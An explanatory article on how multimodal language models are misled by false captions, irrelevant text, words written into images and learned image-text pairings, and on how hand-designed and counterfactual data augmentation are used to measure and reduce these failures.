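# Training multimodal models to resist misleading links between images and text: hand-designed and adversarial data augmentation

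## What a misleading link between image and text is, and how it is measured

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes more than one kind of input, here images and text. Most current ones are multimodal language models, which are large language models with an image reader attached. Given a photograph of a teapot and a list of possible labels, such a model will nearly always pick "teapot". Many models switch to "vase" if the question is preceded by one false sentence stating that the picture shows a vase, even though the photograph is the same and the question is still about the photograph. Cai, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on 2,000 photographs in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Modality Interference in Multimodal Large Language Models*. LLaVA-Next-7B, an open model from 2024 with seven billion parameters, labelled 93.4% correctly without the false sentences and 28.5% with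 them.

This can happen because the model processes images and text together. The language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. A second network, the vision encoder, cuts the image into patches and computes a list of numbers for each patch. A small network called the projector converts these lists into the same format as the text embeddings, and the model puts them all in one sequence. It then applies the same operations to the image and text lists, mainly attention, which updates each list with a weighted average over other lists, using weights computed from the lists themselves. Finally, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the most likely token becomes the answer. Nothing in the sequence labels a list as evidence or as something to ignore. Whether the image or the text determines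 the answer depends on what the model learned from its training examples, and in most of those the text next to an image was presumably true.

One remedy is data augmentation, which adds altered copies of training examples to the training data, each with its right answer. Image recognition has long used this method. For example, a mirrored photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so a model that trains on both versions learns to disregard left and right. In the teapot example, the altered copy has the same photograph, the false sentence about a vase, and "teapot" as the right answer. A person can write such alterations by hand, or an optimiser can search for the alteration that most increases the model's error. Models can fail in more than one way, and the better method depends on the failure.

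### Distraction, contradiction and learned pairings

People often confuse three problems. In distraction, the extra input is irrelevant to the task, such as a sentence about the boiling point of ethanol above the teapot photograph, or a holiday snapshot attached to a grammar question. In contradiction, the text makes a false claim about the picture. In a learned pairing, nothing is wrong with the input, but the model has learned from its training data that two things usually go together, such as a fire hydrant and a street, or questions about the colour of a banana and the answer "yellow", and it answers from that association. Such an association is called a spurious cross-modal correlation, which is a link between image and text that helped predict answers in training but does not determine the right answer.

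A person can recognize distraction or contradiction in a single input, without running a model, by checking whether the sentence is off topic or false for the photograph. Whether the sentence does any damage depends on the model. A learned pairing, by contrast, exists only in the model. A photograph of an empty street with the question "Is there a fire hydrant?" is a good input, and one wrong "yes" could be any kind of mistake. Detecting the pairing requires comparing the model's answers over many photographs of streets and of other places. This matters for augmentation because a person can write a false caption while knowing nothing about the model, but someone has to find a learned pairing before anyone can write examples against it.

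These categories overlap somewhat. A model that follows false captions has probably learned that captions tend to be right, which is itself a very general pairing. Contradictions also vary in strength. In *When Helpful Text Hurts*, Le Thi Thanh, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) kept the image, question and answer options fixed and varied only an added text. Some texts were unrelated to all three, some described the image accurately but didn't address the question, some contradicted the image without favouring any option, and some contradicted it while describing a particular wrong option without naming it. The last group did the most harm, with accuracy drops of up to 53.1%, and the errors were concentrated on the option the text described. The false sentences used by Cai and colleagues are close to this last group, since each one links the image to a wrong answer option. Their results are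 therefore of little use for judging how a model handles a caption that is merely inaccurate.

*Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) includes a small test of how strongly a single word can mislead a model. Seven models were shown a line drawing of a cat with the word "DOG" written over it and asked to name the animal. Six answered "Dog" in all 50 trials, in English and in Chinese. The seventh, Grok 4 Fast, answered "Cat" 12 times out of 50 in English and never in Chinese. Models might do better with a photograph, since a line drawing offers little visual detail. Discarding the text input would not fix the problem, because the word is part of the image.

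Models make similar errors when given a separate wrong caption. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) examined models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In most failures, the model accepted the wrong caption and reasoned consistently from it. When models answered correctly, they often did so by describing the image afresh and never mentioning the caption. This works when the caption is false, but it does not show that the model can tell a false caption from a true one.

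### Modality interference and the prediction change rate

Measuring this requires a task where it is clear which input should determine the answer. Cai and colleagues use image-heavy tasks, such as naming the object in a photograph, where the picture should determine the answer, and text-heavy tasks, such as answering a written exam question, where the text should. They call the other input the irrelevant modality (a modality is a kind of input). Modality interference is a change in the model's answer caused by an input that the task does not need. The term "irrelevant modality" is slightly loose for photographs, because the model needs the text of the question and answer options, and only the added sentence is irrelevant.

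Their definition rests on a small causal graph with two chains that meet at the answer:

- image → image embeddings → answer
- text → text embeddings → answer

In an image-heavy task, the image's chain should determine the model's answer. To test whether the text's chain interferes, the experimenter changes the text and leaves the image alone. In Judea Pearl's notation, this is an intervention, do(text = t′). Because nothing else has changed, any difference in the model's answers is an effect of the text. Cai and colleagues score each question 1 if the model's top answer changes after the intervention and 0 if it stays the same. The average over all questions is the prediction change rate.

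Five invented answers show how it works. Suppose a model labels five photographs, first alone and then with an unrelated sentence in front:

| Photograph | Answer alone | Answer with added sentence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| beagle | beagle | beagle | 0 |
| teapot | teapot | vase | 1 |
| violin | violin | violin | 0 |
| lynx | fox | wolf | 1 |
| canoe | raft | canoe | 1 |

The prediction change rate is 3/5, or 60%. Accuracy is 3/5 both before and after, so accuracy alone would not show that the sentence had any effect. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a real model. In *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, they report that an unrelated sentence changed 7.6% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers on one set of questions but left its accuracy unchanged at 76.4%.

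Cai and colleagues define the rate but report accuracy in their results tables. The fall in accuracy still gives a lower bound on the rate. When LLaVA-Next-7B's accuracy drops by 64.9 points, at least 64.9% of its answers must have changed.

A more serious weakness is that the rate has no control. Almost any edit to an input will move a few answers, and the rate counts those together with the ones that the content of the edit moved. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) deals with this by subtraction: reliance on a cue is the error after a misleading edit minus the error after a matched edit that does not mislead. If the misleading edit pastes a sentence into the picture denying that the object is there, the control pastes in a sentence that agrees. The tests of Cai and colleagues allow a rough version of the same subtraction, since they also tried true but unrelated facts in the same position.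 For LLaVA-Next-7B those cost 3.4 points, so the falsehood accounts for nearly all of the 64.9. (Another measure, the text preference ratio, looks only at how often a model follows the text when text and image disagree.)

### How models without special training do

Cai and colleagues put 15 models through these tests before any extra training of their own. The image-heavy sets were Mini-ImageNet and Caltech-101, both collections of labelled photographs, and the added text was either unrelated scientific facts or a misleading description. The text-heavy sets were OpenBookQA, which has school science questions, and MMLU, which has exam questions from many subjects. There the models received an image of random pixels by default, and the experimenters replaced it with an unrelated real photograph, an all-black canvas or an all-white one. Every task was multiple choice. A selection of the Mini-ImageNet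 results, in percent correct:

| Model | No added text | Unrelated facts | Misleading description |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 92.0 | 87.1 | 13.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 95.3 | 93.4 | 43.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 95.6 | 94.1 | 73.0 |
| LLaVA-Next-7B | 93.4 | 90.0 | 28.5 |
| LLaVA-Next-34B | 98.0 | 96.3 | 90.2 |
| LLaVA-Next-72B | 97.7 | 97.8 | 83.0 |
| LLaVA-Next-110B | 98.4 | 98.3 | 93.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 98.7 | 98.6 | 75.8 |
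| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 98.9 | 98.5 | 94.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 99.6 | 99.1 | 96.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99.3 | 98.8 | 97.2 |

In the LLaVA-Next family, size helps a great deal somewhere between 7 and 34 billion parameters, but the pattern above that is unclear. Cai and colleagues conclude that performance improves steadily with size, and the largest model does outperform the smallest. But under misleading descriptions the 72-billion-parameter model does worse than the 34-billion one, including on Caltech-101 (91.2% against 93.6%).

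A model's generation seems to matter at least as much as its size. Qwen3-VL-4B holds up better than LLaVA-Next-110B, which is more than 25 times larger. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scores 19 points higher than Qwen2-VL-2B under misleading descriptions, with only one billion more parameters. Newer models are not always better, since LLaVA-Next-7B does worse than the older LLaVA-1.5-7B, but Qwen3-VL-8B loses only 2.1 points. The problem is close to gone for recent models on this test, but the test is easy. A model that gets 99% of the photographs right is presumably very sure of most of its answers, so a false sentence is less likely to change them.

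The effects on text-heavy tasks are smaller and harder to interpret. An unrelated photograph lowers InternVL2-2B's accuracy on OpenBookQA from 46.3% to 36.2% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 86.2% to 80.9%. On MMLU, most models lose a point or two. But the baseline is an image of random pixels, which isn't neutral, since many of the models score higher with a plain black or white canvas. Qwen3-VL-4B gets 84% with noise, 86.7% with black and 82.3% with a real photograph, so the photograph lowers the score by 1.7 points relative to noise and 4.4 relative to black. The comparison with black seems fairer, and it makes the measured interference more than twice as large.

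Reasoning does not obviously help. Cai and colleagues tried a step-by-step prompt that includes the question "Are there any misleading parts?" It lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's score under misleading descriptions from 43.5% to 28.9%, but also lowered its score on the unaltered photographs by 14 points, so perhaps the prompt confused a weak model. The stronger Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost about five points under misleading descriptions and almost nothing without them. R1-OneVision-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with extra training in reasoning, scored 84.7% on Caltech-101 with misleading text, compared with 97.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In many of its written traces, R1-OneVision-7B treated the irrelevant input as meaningful evidence and interpreted it at length.

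### Text that is only irrelevant

The unrelated facts in those tests seem to do almost no harm. Wang and colleagues (August 2026) studied this mild condition and found that its effect depends heavily on how the text is presented. They tested four models on four benchmarks of yes-or-no questions about pictures. They took sentences of 13 to 30 words from Wikipedia text, removed any that contained words like "yes" or "no", and used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, to remove any that fit the picture. They asked each question in three forms: alone, with the sentence after it, and with the sentence after it under a line calling it a caption "possibly related to the image".

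For Qwen2-VL-7B on the MME benchmark, the bare sentence changed 4.3% of answers and left accuracy about the same. With the introductory line, 42.0% of answers changed and accuracy fell from 87.6% to 60.1%. The share of "yes" answers fell by 41.7 points, so nearly every change was from "yes" to "no". Most combinations of model and benchmark also shifted toward "no", usually by much less. InternVL3-8B lost 3.7 points of accuracy in the same condition, but LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" more often on the GQA benchmark.

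Wang and colleagues also measured the margin, which is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". A positive margin means the model answers "yes". If *m* is the margin without the extra sentence and *m′* the margin with it, then *m′* ≈ *a·m* + *b* fits the data well. The factor *a* is below 1, so the model's preference shrinks, whichever answer it favoured. The constant *b* is usually negative, which shifts the margin towards "no". For LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether an object is present, one fit gives *a* = 0.554 and *b* = −1.046. An original "yes" then survives only if *m* exceeds 1.046/0.554, or about 1.9, which means the model favoured "yes" over "no" by roughly 87 to 13 before the sentence was added. This fits what Wang and colleagues observed across models, where weak answers flipped and strong ones stayed.

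Wang and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on the attention weights, as a first approximation and not as a demonstrated cause. The weights sum to one, so extra tokens take some share from the picture and the question even if those tokens contain nothing useful. If the original rows have total unnormalised weight *Z* and the new ones *Z′*, the original share shrinks from 1 to *Z*/(*Z* + *Z′*). This would produce a factor below 1, like *a*, and the content of the new rows would supply *b*.

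Their control runs deserve more attention than the main result because they show how much of the effect does not come from the Wikipedia sentence itself. On POPE with LLaVA-1.5-7B, the sentence and its introductory line changed 16.5% of answers when placed after the question and 3.7% when placed before it. The introductory line alone, placed after the question, changed 13.5%. (The main results put this model's change rate on POPE at only 2.3%, so these runs are better for comparing conditions than for estimating the absolute rate.) An experimenter who put the same text before the question would have reported a much smaller problem, and one who left out the word "possibly" might have too, since a neutral introductory line alone changed 6.7%. Augmentation that always places its false or irrelevant text in the same spot, with the same wording around it, covers only a small part of this variation.

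### Finding pairings that no single input reveals

To test for learned pairings, the experimenter has to guess what the model might have paired and then find images that test the guess. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) automates both steps. For a target object such as a fire hydrant, the language model GPT-4 proposes things that often appear alongside it, and a filter removes unsuitable ones, such as parts of the object itself. An object detector then scores every image in a large collection for each proposed companion. SpurLens gives the model under test the 50 or 100 highest-scoring and lowest-scoring images, with three phrasings of "do you see a fire hydrant?" The gap is the difference in the rate of "yes" answers between the two groups. If all the images contain a hydrant, the gap measures how much recognition depends on the companion. If none do, it measures how much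 the companion alone leads the model to report a hydrant that isn't there.

Llama-3.2, an open model from Meta, recognises hydrants 96% of the time in street scenes and 83% of the time in unusual places such as a warehouse. It reports a hydrant seven times as often in street scenes that have none as in random images. Averaged over objects, the recognition gaps for five models range from 5.9 to 20.4 percentage points. These are worst cases, because SpurLens keeps the companion with the largest gap for each object. The largest of many noisy gaps will be positive even by chance, but Hosseini and colleagues compared their gaps with a random baseline and concluded that chance does not explain them.

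Newer models are not clearly less prone to this error. On a subset of the photograph collection ImageNet, Qwen3.5-9B, from 2026, reports absent objects on 18.8% of images with the companion and 1.9% without it, compared with 12.1% and 0.5% for the older Qwen2-VL-7B. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the newer model does better. These figures cannot be used to rank models, since each model is tested with its own worst companion. Still, they show no improvement like the one on Mini-ImageNet, where the false-caption problem nearly disappeared.

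Hosseini and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the output of a vision encoder, with no language model involved, and found gaps of about six points, similar to those of the full Qwen2-VL. This suggests that some of the pairing is already in the image embeddings before they are combined with text. Warning the model about the specific companion in the prompt did not remove the gap. Augmented training that leaves the vision encoder fixed, as Cai and colleagues do, would have to teach the language model to work around the pairing in the embeddings.

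*MM-SPUBENCH* (2024) collects images that CLIP misclassifies, on the theory that the wrong label hints at the misleading cue, and uses GPT-4V to write multiple-choice questions about them. Its 2,400 questions fall into nine categories, including background, companion objects, relative size and unusual viewing angle. One image shows a boot held upright in a bathroom, and the tempting wrong answer is "a container for liquids", which would fit the mouthwash nearby. Scores ranged from 22.6% for InstructBLIP-7B, below the 25% expected from guessing, to about 81% for GPT-4V. However, a wrong answer does not prove that a misleading link caused the error. The boot may just be hard to make out, and the benchmark has no matched picture of a boot in a hallway for comparison.

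Measuring pairings between a type of question and its usual answer requires another design. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) keeps 540 images fixed and varies the questions, from the original wording to questions that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote from the image alone. If accuracy falls as the wording moves away from familiar patterns, the model was presumably answering partly from those patterns. The new questions do require the image, since six open models got between 1% and 9% right without it. But at least some of the rewriting also aimed to make the questions harder, which would lower accuracy even for a model that doesn't rely on familiar patterns.

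## The case for writing the misleading inputs by hand

A hand-designed perturbation is a change to the input chosen by a person or a fixed rule, such as a false caption or a blank image. The main argument for it is that whoever sets up a task usually knows which input determines the answer. In photo labelling the photograph does, so a designer can put any sentence, true or false, in front of the question without relabelling the sample. With enough such samples, the model should learn to ignore the sentence. In the causal graph that Cai and colleagues use, the unaltered samples strengthen the chain from image to answer, and the altered ones train the model not to let the text's chain interfere.

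The designer can also choose realistic mistakes, such as the wrong captions and irrelevant photographs that people attach in practice. Anyone can inspect the altered samples and see what the model is meant to learn from them, which is not true of noise that an optimiser adds to the embeddings. But this case depends on the right answer staying the same, so edits that change it need a separate argument.

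### How to fill a training batch

Cai and colleagues make multiple-choice questions from about 13,000 training photographs in Mini-ImageNet and Caltech-101, and from written questions in OpenBookQA and MMLU. They add ordinary visual question-answering samples, which require both the picture and the words. For the LLaVA models these come from LLaVA-Instruct, a set of about 625,000 samples from the models' original training.

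The alterations are the same ones as in their tests: an unrelated fact or a misleading description before a photograph question, and an unrelated photograph or a blank canvas in place of the random pixels that accompany a written question. The following pair is invented, but it follows the pattern of their misleading descriptions:

| | Original sample | Altered sample |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Photograph of a teapot | The same photograph |
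| Text | Which object does the picture show? A. violin B. vase C. teapot D. canoe. Answer with one letter. | The picture shows a tall vase with a narrow neck. Which object does the picture show? A. violin B. vase C. teapot D. canoe. Answer with one letter. |
| Right answer | C | C |

A batch is the group of samples that the model processes before each update of its weights. Cai and colleagues fill each batch with photograph questions, written questions and ordinary samples. They then make an altered copy of each photograph question and each written question, and keep both versions. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, they use a batch size of eight per processor, with a quarter of the places for photograph questions and a quarter for written questions. If the eight does not include the altered copies, each processor handles 12 samples, made up of two photograph questions, two written questions, four ordinary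 samples and four altered copies.

The ordinary samples stay unchanged at this stage. Answering a question like "What is the man on the left holding?" requires both the image and the text, so a designer can't replace either one and be sure that the answer stays the same. These samples presumably also keep the model from ignoring one input.

The main training loss is the usual negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, averaged over the batch. If the model gives "teapot" a probability of 0.3 on the altered sample, that sample's loss is −ln 0.3, or about 1.2. Training makes one pass through the data and updates only the language model and the projector.

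### A penalty for changing the answer

The main loss treats the two versions of a question as unrelated samples. Cai and colleagues also try a consistency loss, which is a training penalty on differences between the model's predictions for an original input and its altered version. One form of it uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

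*L* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ Σᵥ *p*ᵢ(*v*) · ln[ *p*ᵢ(*v*) / *q*ᵢ(*v*) ]

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the answer, *p*ᵢ(*v*) is the probability of token *v* at position *i* for the original input, and *q*ᵢ(*v*) is the same for the altered input. (The full formula also has a temperature, which flattens or sharpens the probabilities, but their setting of 1 leaves them unchanged.)

Suppose the answer is a single token and only "teapot" and "vase" are possible. The model gives them 0.9 and 0.1 without the false sentence, and 0.3 and 0.7 with it. The penalty is then

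0.9 · ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.7) = 0.989 − 0.195 = 0.794.

Their listed settings for LLaVA-1.5-7B use the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence. It averages the two sets of probabilities, which gives 0.6 and 0.4 here, and then takes the mean of each set's KL divergence from that average, which is (0.226 + 0.184)/2, or 0.205. The JS divergence cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69, so a pair with very different answers cannot dominate an update.

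The penalty is zero whenever the two predictions agree, even if both are "vase" with near certainty. It therefore cannot train the model to give the right answer and has to be used with the main loss. It is also very small in these settings. With a weight of 0.01, the JS penalty in the example adds 0.002 to the training objective, while the main loss on the altered sample adds 1.2.

The KL penalty made less than a point of difference under misleading descriptions for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which was already close to the ceiling. InstructBLIP-7B, trained on the altered samples, scored 38.2% on Mini-ImageNet with misleading descriptions without the penalty and 98.3% with it. This large gap is odd, because the main loss already rewards the right answer on this kind of sample. The 38.2% score suggests that the model trained without the penalty had not fitted its own training data, so the penalty may have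 helped with an optimisation problem as well as with consistency.

### Results on alterations from the training data

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, training on the altered samples, without the consistency loss, raised accuracy on Mini-ImageNet with misleading descriptions from 43.5% to 98.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning, which used only the visual question-answering samples, left it at 41.5%. The other results, in percent correct:

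| Test | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Hand-designed perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, no added text | 95.3 | 94.3 | 98.2 |
| Mini-ImageNet, misleading description | 43.5 | 41.5 | 98.1 |
| Caltech-101, misleading description | 57.4 | 46.3 | 99.0 |
| OpenBookQA, random pixels | 62.4 | 61.3 | 78.6 |
| OpenBookQA, unrelated photograph | 56.4 | 55.5 | 77.2 |
| MMLU, random pixels | 46.3 | 46.8 | 51.1 |
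| MMLU, unrelated photograph | 45.2 | 45.6 | 50.7 |

The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning does not isolate the effect of the altered samples, because the hand-designed mix also contains thousands of unaltered questions from the same datasets as the tests, and the ordinary mix has none. On OpenBookQA, accuracy with random pixels rose by 16 points. Interference is not the issue with random pixels, so that gain must come mostly from practice on school science questions. The gap between accuracy with random pixels and accuracy with an unrelated photograph is a better measure of interference, and it shrank from 6.0 points to 1.4. A cleaner control would train on the same questions without the altered copies, but Cai and colleagues did not run it. Still, practice alone is unlikely to explain the Mini-ImageNet result, since the model already recognised 95.3% of the objects before the training.

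Newer models have less to gain on photographs. Training raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score on Mini-ImageNet with misleading descriptions from 94.9% to 98.6%. But it also cut the model's gap on OpenBookQA from 5.3 points to 0.4, so the method has some use even where false captions do little harm.

A model could score well on these tests simply by ruling out whatever the description mentions, because a misleading description in this format always points to a wrong option. After the training, LLaVA-1.5-7B does slightly better on Caltech-101 with a misleading description (99.0%) than without one (98.5%). This is consistent with such a habit, although the difference is about five photographs out of 1,020. A model with this habit would rule out the correct option when given a true caption.

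Cai and colleagues acknowledge that people can always think of new misleading inputs, so no list of them is complete. Separate tests are needed to determine whether training on some alterations protects against others.

### Adding text that is sometimes true

In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) write or select three texts to go with each question about a picture. The matching text contains enough information to answer correctly without the picture. The corrupted text also contains enough information to answer, but the answer it supports is wrong. The irrelevant text is a random passage from Wikipedia. For example, one question asks which green vegetable is on a pizza, and the right answer is pepper. The matching text mentions slices of green pepper, the corrupted text mentions broccoli florets, and the irrelevant text is about the education of a Kentucky politician.

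GPT-4o wrote the matching and corrupted texts, with instructions to give both a similar sentence structure so that style would not reveal which was false. This still counts as hand design, because people decided what kind of text to add and no optimiser searched for the most damaging one. To check that the matching texts led to correct answers and the corrupted ones to wrong answers, Deng and colleagues gave models the texts without the pictures. GPT-4o answered 90.1% of questions about everyday photographs correctly from the matching texts and 17.6% from the corrupted ones.

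The test set has 5,500 questions about everyday photographs (the VQAv2 dataset), scanned documents (DocVQA), mathematics problems with figures (MathVista) and screenshots of webpages, where the task is to name the brand. All ten models date from 2024. Every prompt included a warning that the text might be wrong.

Their main measure is the text preference ratio. The experimenter asks the model each question with the picture only, with the text only and with both, and keeps the questions on which the picture-only and text-only answers differ. The ratio is *t*/(*t* + *v*), where *t* is the number of combined answers that match the text-only answer and *v* is the number that match the picture-only answer. Suppose there are 100 such questions, and the combined answer matches the text-only answer on 60, the picture-only answer on 20 and neither on 20. The ratio is 60/80, or 75%.

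A high ratio is bad when the text is corrupted, but often good when the text matches the image, because the text is then right. The ratio also leaves out answers that agree with neither input, so it can hide a large loss of accuracy. With corrupted texts on VQAv2, Qwen2-VL-7B has a ratio of 29%, close to GPT-4o's 27%. But Qwen2-VL-7B loses 35 points of accuracy and GPT-4o loses eight, so many of Qwen2-VL-7B's answers probably agreed with neither the image nor the text. The ratio is most useful alongside accuracy, and for comparing how one model treats matching and corrupted texts.

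LLaVA-NeXT-7B had the same ratio, 86%, with matching and corrupted texts. Its accuracy on VQAv2 fell from 79.5% without added text to 28.7% with corrupted text, and telling it to focus on the image raised that only to 34.3%. Claude Sonnet had a ratio of 10% with corrupted texts and lost no accuracy.

Deng and colleagues also found that models follow a text more when it resembles the question, even if it has nothing to do with the picture. Random Wikipedia passages are therefore rather easy distractors, and passages that seem to be about the question make harder ones. The order of the inputs mattered for Phi-3.5, a small model from Microsoft, which followed the text more when it came before the image. Models also tend to follow the text when they have high confidence in their text-only answer and low confidence in their picture-only answer.

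### Teaching a model to tell true text from false

For training, Deng and colleagues used only 1,000 samples, in equal shares of five types: text-only samples, ordinary picture questions, and picture questions with matching, corrupted or irrelevant text. The picture questions come from VQAv2 but do not overlap with the test questions. The training ran for three passes and used LoRA, a method that adds a small number of new weights and leaves the original ones alone. Accuracy on VQAv2 changed as follows, in percent:

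| Added text | LLaVA-NeXT-7B before | LLaVA-NeXT-7B after | Qwen2-VL-7B before | Qwen2-VL-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.45 | 77.48 | 85.51 | 84.18 |
| Matching | 92.32 | 87.56 | 92.76 | 87.01 |
| Corrupted | 28.69 | 71.25 | 50.79 | 82.72 |
| Irrelevant | 79.43 | 77.32 | 83.70 | 84.00 |

The rise from 28.69% to 71.25% with corrupted text is large for 1,000 samples, and the model did not achieve it by ignoring text altogether. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's text preference ratio fell from 86% to 20% with corrupted text, but only to 60% with matching text. The training taught it to distinguish the two, but it also lost about five points with matching text, so it now disregards some text it should use.

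The improvement carried over to other kinds of images to varying degrees. On scanned documents with corrupted text, LLaVA-NeXT-7B went from 10.0% to 42.8% and Qwen2-VL-7B from 57.5% to 84.3%. On MathVista, LLaVA-NeXT-7B went from 19.7% to 23.5% and Qwen2-VL-7B from 28.9% to 40.3%. In the brand test, replacing the webpage's text with an irrelevant passage had reduced LLaVA-NeXT-7B's score to 16.3%, and training raised it to 69.1%.

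Deng and colleagues attribute the small gains on MathVista to its distance from everyday photographs. The gains may also be small simply because LLaVA-NeXT-7B is weak at these problems. To reject a false text, a model needs some idea of the right answer, and LLaVA-NeXT-7B solves only 36% of the MathVista problems without added text. The other results roughly fit this explanation: LLaVA-NeXT-7B on documents and Qwen2-VL-7B on mathematics each get a little over half the questions right without added text, and after the training both score just above 40% with corrupted text. If this is right, improving such models' perception would help them more than training them on more false captions.

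The training data includes matching texts to discourage the model from ignoring all added text. If every added text were false or irrelevant, a model that ignored them all could get every training sample right. Deng and colleagues make this point about their test set, where a model that rejects everything would otherwise look robust, but it applies equally to training.

Matching texts only weakly discourage the model from ignoring text, though. LLaVA-NeXT-7B answers 79% of the VQAv2 questions correctly from the picture alone, so a true text can improve its answers only on the remaining fifth. This may be why the text-only samples also mattered, since a model cannot answer those without using the text. When Deng and colleagues left them out and kept the total number of samples constant, the model tended to reject text indiscriminately, including text that would have helped. More data also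 helped the model distinguish corrupted texts from matching ones. As the training set grew, the ratio with corrupted texts fell from 58% to 25%, while the ratio with matching texts stayed about the same.

They also offer a theoretical explanation for why models rely so heavily on text. If a model trains on *N* text-only samples and *M* samples with pictures, then under certain assumptions the upper bound on its expected error for samples with pictures includes the term *N*/(*N* + *M*) · *ε*, where *ε* is the largest possible difference between the model's errors on the two kinds of data. The bound for text-only samples has *M*/(*N* + *M*) · *ε* instead. Since developers build these models on language models, *N* is far larger than *M*. If it is nine times larger, the term is 0.9*ε* for samples with pictures and 0.1*ε* for text-only samples. This is suggestive at best, because an upper bound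 does not give the actual error, and average error does not measure which input a model follows when image and text disagree.

Cai and colleagues add only off-topic or false sentences to their photograph questions, so their tests cannot distinguish a model that checks the sentence against the picture from one that ignores it. Ignoring the sentence is the aim in pure photo labelling, but it becomes a problem when the same model later has to use a caption that contains something the picture does not show.

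### Words written into the picture

A misleading word can also be inside the picture, like the "DOG" written over the drawing of a cat. Researchers call this a typographic attack. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,162 real photographs with such words and found that they still mislead strong multimodal language models, especially those whose vision encoder is easy to mislead. Larger language models reduced the problem and also understood the writing better, so a model can become more robust without getting worse at reading.

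Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Read or Ignore?*, train a model on pictures with misleading words. They start from TextVQA, a set of photographs with questions about the writing in them. The photographs come from a larger collection that also lists the objects in each picture, so they can ask about the objects too. Both kinds of question then get their own misleading word:

- For a question about an object, they write the name of a wrong option into the picture. If the right answer is "traffic sign", the word might be "fire hydrant". Words for similar things mislead models more than words for unrelated things.
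- For a question about writing, such as which numbers are on the signs, the language model Llama-3 proposes a plausible wrong answer, such as "300". They place it at a distance from the writing that contains the right answer.

The words never cover existing writing, and their font size, colour and position vary at random. The right answer stays the same in both cases, so the alterations preserve the label, like those of Cai and colleagues.

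The mix of questions also matters. Waseda and colleagues found that defences which make a model less sensitive to writing in general protect it on object questions but make it worse at reading. They instead used ordinary fine-tuning on a balanced mix of the two kinds of altered question, which protected models against the misleading words without suppressing their ability to read.

This design is sound because both kinds of question use the same scenes, so the model cannot tell from the scene whether to read. But it can tell from the question, since the added word is always false when the question is which object is present, and some of the writing always matters when the question is about the signs. The questions about signs are a partial exception, because the model has to use one piece of writing and disregard another. Deng and colleagues' task is harder in that the same question can come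 with a true text or a false one. The test pictures were also made the same way as the training pictures, with words added by computer, so the protection may not extend to real notes like those in Westerhoff and colleagues' photographs.

Training may not be necessary for this problem. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) traces it to specific components of CLIP's vision encoder, which many multimodal models use. These components respond disproportionately to written words. Adjusting their attention weights, without any training, protected object classification better than existing defences, including ones that use training. For a system that only labels objects, this is a serious alternative to hand-written samples. But a model that ignores writing can also label objects well, so a fair comparison would also need questions about the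 writing.

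## The case for editing images and texts so that the correct match changes

Most of the alterations in the previous section leave the right answer unchanged, so they reward a model for reacting less to captions or images, which helps it resist false captions and unrelated photographs. Deng and colleagues had to add true texts and text-only samples to keep their models from rejecting all text. A counterfactual edit, by contrast, slightly alters an image or text so that a different answer or caption becomes correct, and a model that doesn't react to the edit gets it wrong.

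Models often fail to change their answer when an edit to the image changes the correct one. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined 197 pairs of images in which an edit changes the correct count, such as the number of an animal's legs, while the question stays the same. Qwen-3B, a small open model, answered correctly for 138 of the normal images and 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of those 138 cases, it gave the old answer after the edit. These inputs contain no false caption or distraction, so training a model to ignore captions would not obviously help.

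One photograph can supply both kinds of training signal. Suppose it shows a man in a green tie and the question is "What colour is the man's tie?"

| Change to the sample | Right answer | What the model should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Add the caption "The man wears a red tie" | green | The caption does not settle the question |
| Repaint the wall behind him | green | The wall does not matter |
| Recolour the tie red | red | The tie's colour settles the question |

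A model that always answers "green" gets the first two rows right and would incur no consistency loss, but it gets the third row wrong. A model trained only on edits like the third might learn that any sign of editing means the usual answer is wrong. Edits like the second guard against that, so the two signals complement each other. The changed-answer signal takes more work to produce, since someone has to make the edit convincingly and know the new answer.

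### A test that changes the usual answers

This line of work developed around a test called VQA-CP (visual question answering under changing priors). In an ordinary dataset, the same answers are common in training and testing, so a model can answer some questions correctly by memorising common answers. On the VQA v2 dataset, always giving the most common training answer for each question type scores 32% without using the image.

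In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) removed this advantage by dividing the existing questions differently between training and testing. They grouped the questions by type, meaning the first few words, and by answer, then assigned each whole group to either training or testing. "What color is the dog?" with the answer "white" is in the same group as "What color is the plate?" with the answer "white", but the dog question with the answer "black" is in a different group. In the first version of the resulting dataset, VQA-CP, the most common answer to "what sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in testing. The procedure also ensures that nearly all the words in the test questions occur in training, so that models don't fail because of unfamiliar vocabulary.

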